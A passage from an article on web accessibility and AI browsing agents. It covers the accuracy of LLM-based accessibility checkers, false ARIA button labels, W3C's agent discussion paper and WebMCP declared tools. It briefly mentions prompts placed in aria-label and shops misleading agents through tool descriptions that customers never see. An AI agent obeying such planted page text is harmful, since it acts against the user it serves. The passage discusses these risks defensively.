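
| Checker | Faults found | Reported faults that were real |
|---|---|---|
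| InterA11y | 79.0% | 93.1% |
| Browser Use | 36.0% | 75.6% |
| Browser Use with InterA11y's tools | 42.3% | 83.4% |
| AgentLab | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| AgentLab with InterA11y's tools | 44.9% | 88.3% |

Of the 197 elements, 107 had a fault. InterA11y found about 85 of these and raised about six false alarms. The strongest earlier checker based on a language model found 44.4% of the faulty elements.

The study's ten criteria leave out Label in Name, so these numbers don't show how well InterA11y would find a false button name. The criteria do include text alternatives for images and the purpose of links, and InterA11y found nearly all the faults of those kinds, so it would probably catch the appliance manual's alt text. Extending it to button names looks feasible, since its tools already collect the page's code and pictures of the page's elements. Zhong and colleagues found that most errors in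 earlier checkers came from missing rubrics, missing evidence, or misreading the evidence or the rules, and few came from other failures of the model. A good rubric for names might therefore help a lot, but nobody has tested one in this system.

The 93.1% understates the problem of false alarms for labels, because more than half of the elements in the test had a fault. If one name in 200 is false and InterA11y keeps the same rates of hits and false alarms, then among 10,000 controls it would find about 40 of the 50 false names and wrongly report about 690 others. Only about 5% of its alarms would be correct, but a person would have about 730 controls to review instead of 10,000.

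With the cheapest model tested, InterA11y cost just under one cent per case (one element judged on one criterion). At that rate, checking 10,000 names would cost about $94, and a shop could check every control on its checkout for very little money. Speed is more of a constraint. Each case took 109 seconds, so 10,000 cases would take about 300 hours if run one at a time.

The study also used saved copies of pages, without the servers behind them. On a saved copy, a checker can detect that a button shows "Save" but is named "Cancel". It can't press the button to test whether the address changes, which is the only sure way to catch a button whose name and visible text are both wrong. A site's own developers have an advantage here because they can run the checker on a test version of the shop, with invented customers and no real cards, and let it press everything.

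AccessGuru, a system by Fathallah and colleagues, looks for mislabeled buttons, poor alt text, and form fields whose labels don't describe what to enter. They rate a mislabeled button as critical, the same as a button without a name. That rating seems right for screen-reader users and perhaps too lenient for agents.

AccessGuru gives the model the page's HTML, a screenshot of the whole page and the list of faults. The model returns the name of each fault with the HTML it affects. The program then discards any HTML that isn't on the page, but the model can still misjudge elements that are. When Zhong and colleagues ran AccessGuru on their 682 cases with four recent models, the share of its reports that were wrong differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best model and the worst. A site that relies on such a checker should retest it after changing the model.

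### Repairs that introduce false labels

AccessGuru also rewrites the faulty code. The researchers score each fault from 1 to 5 by severity, and the system reduced the total score by up to 84% on average, compared with at most 50% for earlier methods. A lower score doesn't guarantee that the new names are accurate, as one of their examples suggests.

The researchers' sample page about vitamins has a button that contains only a picture. AccessGuru named it "Subscribe to Vitamin Newsletter". The button's code includes "subscribe-button", but the page never mentions a newsletter. The text above the button invites readers to choose topics for a "personalized vitamin guide", so the button may well order the guide. For this repair, the model received the button's HTML and the page's address and subject, but apparently not the picture. The researchers made the page up, so there is no correct label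 to compare with AccessGuru's. On a real site, a guess like this could replace a missing label with a false one, and an agent would no longer have a reason to check the button with a screenshot.

In another repair on the same page, AccessGuru removed the attribute that marked each checkbox as unticked even when it was ticked. But it also gave each checkbox an aria-label that repeats the words beside it. The browser already took the name from those words, so the label adds nothing now and could become false after a later edit.

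AccessGuru's corrections for faults of meaning were on average 77% similar to those of human developers, across 55 examples. Similarity is a loose test for button names, because "Save changes" and "Discard changes" are fairly similar even though confusing them would be a serious mistake.

For a button with accurate visible text, the safer repair is to delete the aria-label. The checkout page's grey button would then be named "Cancel", and both buttons on the address form would get the right names. If the visible text later changed, the name would change too. A program shouldn't delete every mismatched label, since "Add blue kettle to cart" is a better name than "Add to cart" on a page of thirty products. But a developer can keep the product in the name by pointing aria-labelledby at the button's text and the product's title, so that the browser builds the name from words on the screen.

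Icon buttons need a written name, and a model's suggestion is a useful draft. Someone who knows what the button does should approve the name, or at least someone should press the button on a test site before the name is used.

### Should sites add ARIA labels for agents?

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it told site owners they could improve compatibility by "adding descriptive roles, labels, and states to interactive elements".

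The best argument for this advice is that it gives sites a financial reason to do what disabled people have wanted for decades. After years of guidelines and lawsuits, about one button in ten and one form field in four still have no name. A shop that never counted the blind customers it lost may take notice when agents fail to buy things. On the worst site in AudioEye's study, agents completed three times as many tasks after accessibility repairs, and a shop that believed even half of that improvement would have a business case for making them.

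Agent traffic is growing quickly enough to make the argument plausible. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, cites figures from Cloudflare, whose network many sites use, showing that agents sent more than 18 times as many requests a day in September 2026 as a year earlier. According to the security company HUMAN, online shops received 43.8% of agent traffic in June.

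The best argument against the advice is that site owners will write whatever they think helps their sales. In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, Roselli points out that search-engine marketers have stuffed alt text with keywords for decades, and reports that he has already seen the same done to aria-label. He expects invitations like OpenAI's to leave elements with ARIA that is redundant "at best, and the wrong thing at worst", and blind customers would have to listen to all of it. He advises ignoring ARIA for ARIA's sake.

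Later additions to Roselli's post include a piece by Steve Faulkner on building with semantics first, which means choosing the right HTML element before using ARIA. W3C also recommends this in its "first rule" of ARIA, which is to use a native HTML element or attribute if one already does the job.

OpenAI also told owners to follow best practices for ARIA, which include that rule. But adding labels is good advice for only some buttons, and the survey figures show roughly how many. On desktop pages, 9% of buttons have no name and 28% get theirs from an aria-label. Most of the remaining 63% or so probably get their names from their own visible text. Suppose a site with 1,000 buttons takes the advice literally and writes an accurate aria-label for every button that lacks one. It would fix 90 missing names and add 630 unnecessary labels. If 5% of the new labels go out of date over the next few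 years, the site will have about 36 false names, compared with four or five if it had labeled only the 90 buttons without names.

So the advice is sound for controls without a name, but for controls that already have one, it makes a false label possible where none existed. No one seems to have counted how many sites followed the advice or how much keyword stuffing resulted. ARIA use rose sharply between the 2025 and 2026 WebAIM surveys, but it had already been rising for years.

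Labels written for a particular agent can also outlast it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the Atlas browser no longer receives updates. OpenAI had scheduled its shutdown for August 2026, less than ten months after launch. In June, Atlas still produced 16.5% of the agent traffic that HUMAN measured, behind Perplexity's Comet and Claude. Any labels that sites wrote for Atlas remain in their pages, where other agents and screen-reader users will continue to read them.

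It is also uncertain whether money spent on agents will benefit disabled people. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, thinks it could help accessibility, harm it or have little to do with it. A shop might label its buttons for agents but leave its menus unusable from a keyboard, or it might leave the page unchanged and build a separate interface for agents.

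### W3C's discussion paper

Le Hegaret is W3C's head of technical strategy, and his paper sets out how the organisation might respond. W3C published it on October 21, 2026, for discussion at its annual meeting. It is not a standard, and W3C's members have not agreed to it.

According to Accessibility.build's *W3C's Plan for the Agentic Web Puts Accessibility First on Paper* (2026), the plan proposes a nine-point declaration that includes the principle "accessibility for people comes first". Under the plan, site owners should not repurpose alt text and other accessibility information for machines at people's expense. It lists the risks that optimizing ARIA for agents could break pages for people and that generated alt text could be inaccurate. It also calls for W3C's ARIA group to write guidance against misuse, including placing prompts in aria-label. Groups whose technology agents already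 use would list what agents need to work reliably and what people need for safety and control, with people's needs taking priority in any conflict.

Developers could cite guidance like this when a marketing team wants keywords in button names. It would do little about labels that go out of date, since nobody writes those on purpose, and a dishonest shop would ignore it. W3C already has a rule against names that omit the visible text, but Davies found apparent violations of it on 28% of shop product pages.

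The paper also states that agents would benefit from "explicit descriptions alongside existing HTML and accessibility information". Each description would be another text about the same control that somebody would have to keep accurate. Le Hegaret leaves open who would check it.

Cornelißen (2026) argues in *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* that this is a good time to set rules, because agents visit shops in large numbers but rarely buy. HUMAN found that only 2.3% of agent visits in June reached a checkout or payment page. That is encouraging, but agent visits are growing fast, so even a small share could soon mean many orders.

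### Declared functions instead of buttons

WebMCP would let an agent use a site's functions without clicking its buttons. The site declares tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. The agent reads these declarations and calls a tool, and the page runs the matching function. Developers can define tools in JavaScript or by annotating an HTML form. Google (2026) has offered WebMCP as a trial since Chrome 149 and warns that it may change.

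On the address form, the agent would no longer have to choose between two buttons. It might find this tool, shown here in simplified form:

```
name:         save_address
description:  "Saves a new delivery address"
input:        address (text)
```

The agent calls save_address with "9 Park Road", and the swapped names on the buttons no longer matter.

Google argues that this is more reliable than clicking through a page, where the agent has to interpret every step. Salkever (2026, *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface*) adds that the site can reuse its existing login and business logic, and that an agent no longer fails because a button moves or a label changes. A simple calculation partly supports them. If a booking takes 12 clicks and each control has a 0.5% chance of a false label, the agent will encounter at least one false label in about 5.8% of bookings (1 − 0.995¹²). A single tool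 with the same chance of a false description would mislead it in 0.5% of bookings. But that one false description could affect the whole booking, and there would be no intermediate page to reveal the error.

A WebMCP tool's description can be false in the same way as an aria-label. If a developer connects save_address to the function that discards changes, an agent that reads the description and calls the tool will lose the address. One of Lighthouse's WebMCP audits checks whether a tool's definition has a valid format, and this tool would pass it.

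The team behind WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. In *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, Hidde quotes the team's point that an agent still has to choose a tool by its name and description. According to WebMCP's own specification, there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior", so a tool's description can be false just as a button's label can.

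This objection shows that WebMCP doesn't solve the problem. It isn't a reason to prefer the accessibility tree, though, because ARIA also doesn't guarantee that a button's name matches what the button does.

WebKit's other, stronger objection is that if a site is hard for agents to use, its owner should fix the HTML and ARIA, so that people benefit too. Grigsby (2026) reports in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* that the team regards an agent acting for a user as "in effect, assistive technology". WebMCP is not designed for accessibility technology, according to its specification, so a shop could give agents a clear list of functions and leave blind customers with the unlabeled buttons.

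A separate layer would also remove a check on false labels. Screen-reader users hear aria-labels, and some complain when one is wrong. Few people other than developers would read a tool's description, so a shop could mislead agents there without customers normally seeing it. Agent-only text would also no longer be suspicious in itself, because every site with WebMCP would have some.

The counterargument is that site owners still leave out labels, even though HTML and ARIA have been available for many years. Osman agrees with WebKit about the architecture but doesn't think opposition is enough. He cites Léonie Watson, who chairs W3C's board and uses a screen reader. She has described an agentic assistant that lets her search for clothes, ask about them and fill a basket by voice, which is almost the only way she has been able to shop for clothes independently. If declared functions made such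 assistants more reliable, some blind people would gain more from them than from waiting another decade for sites to label their buttons properly.

A program can test a tool fairly easily, which is one practical advantage tools have over buttons. In a W3C security discussion in November 2025, Jones called for a separate layer to test a tool's declared intent against its results. On a test copy of the shop, the test could simply call save_address with "9 Park Road", open the account page and check which address is there. The same test works on the Save button, and a developer could run it before every release.
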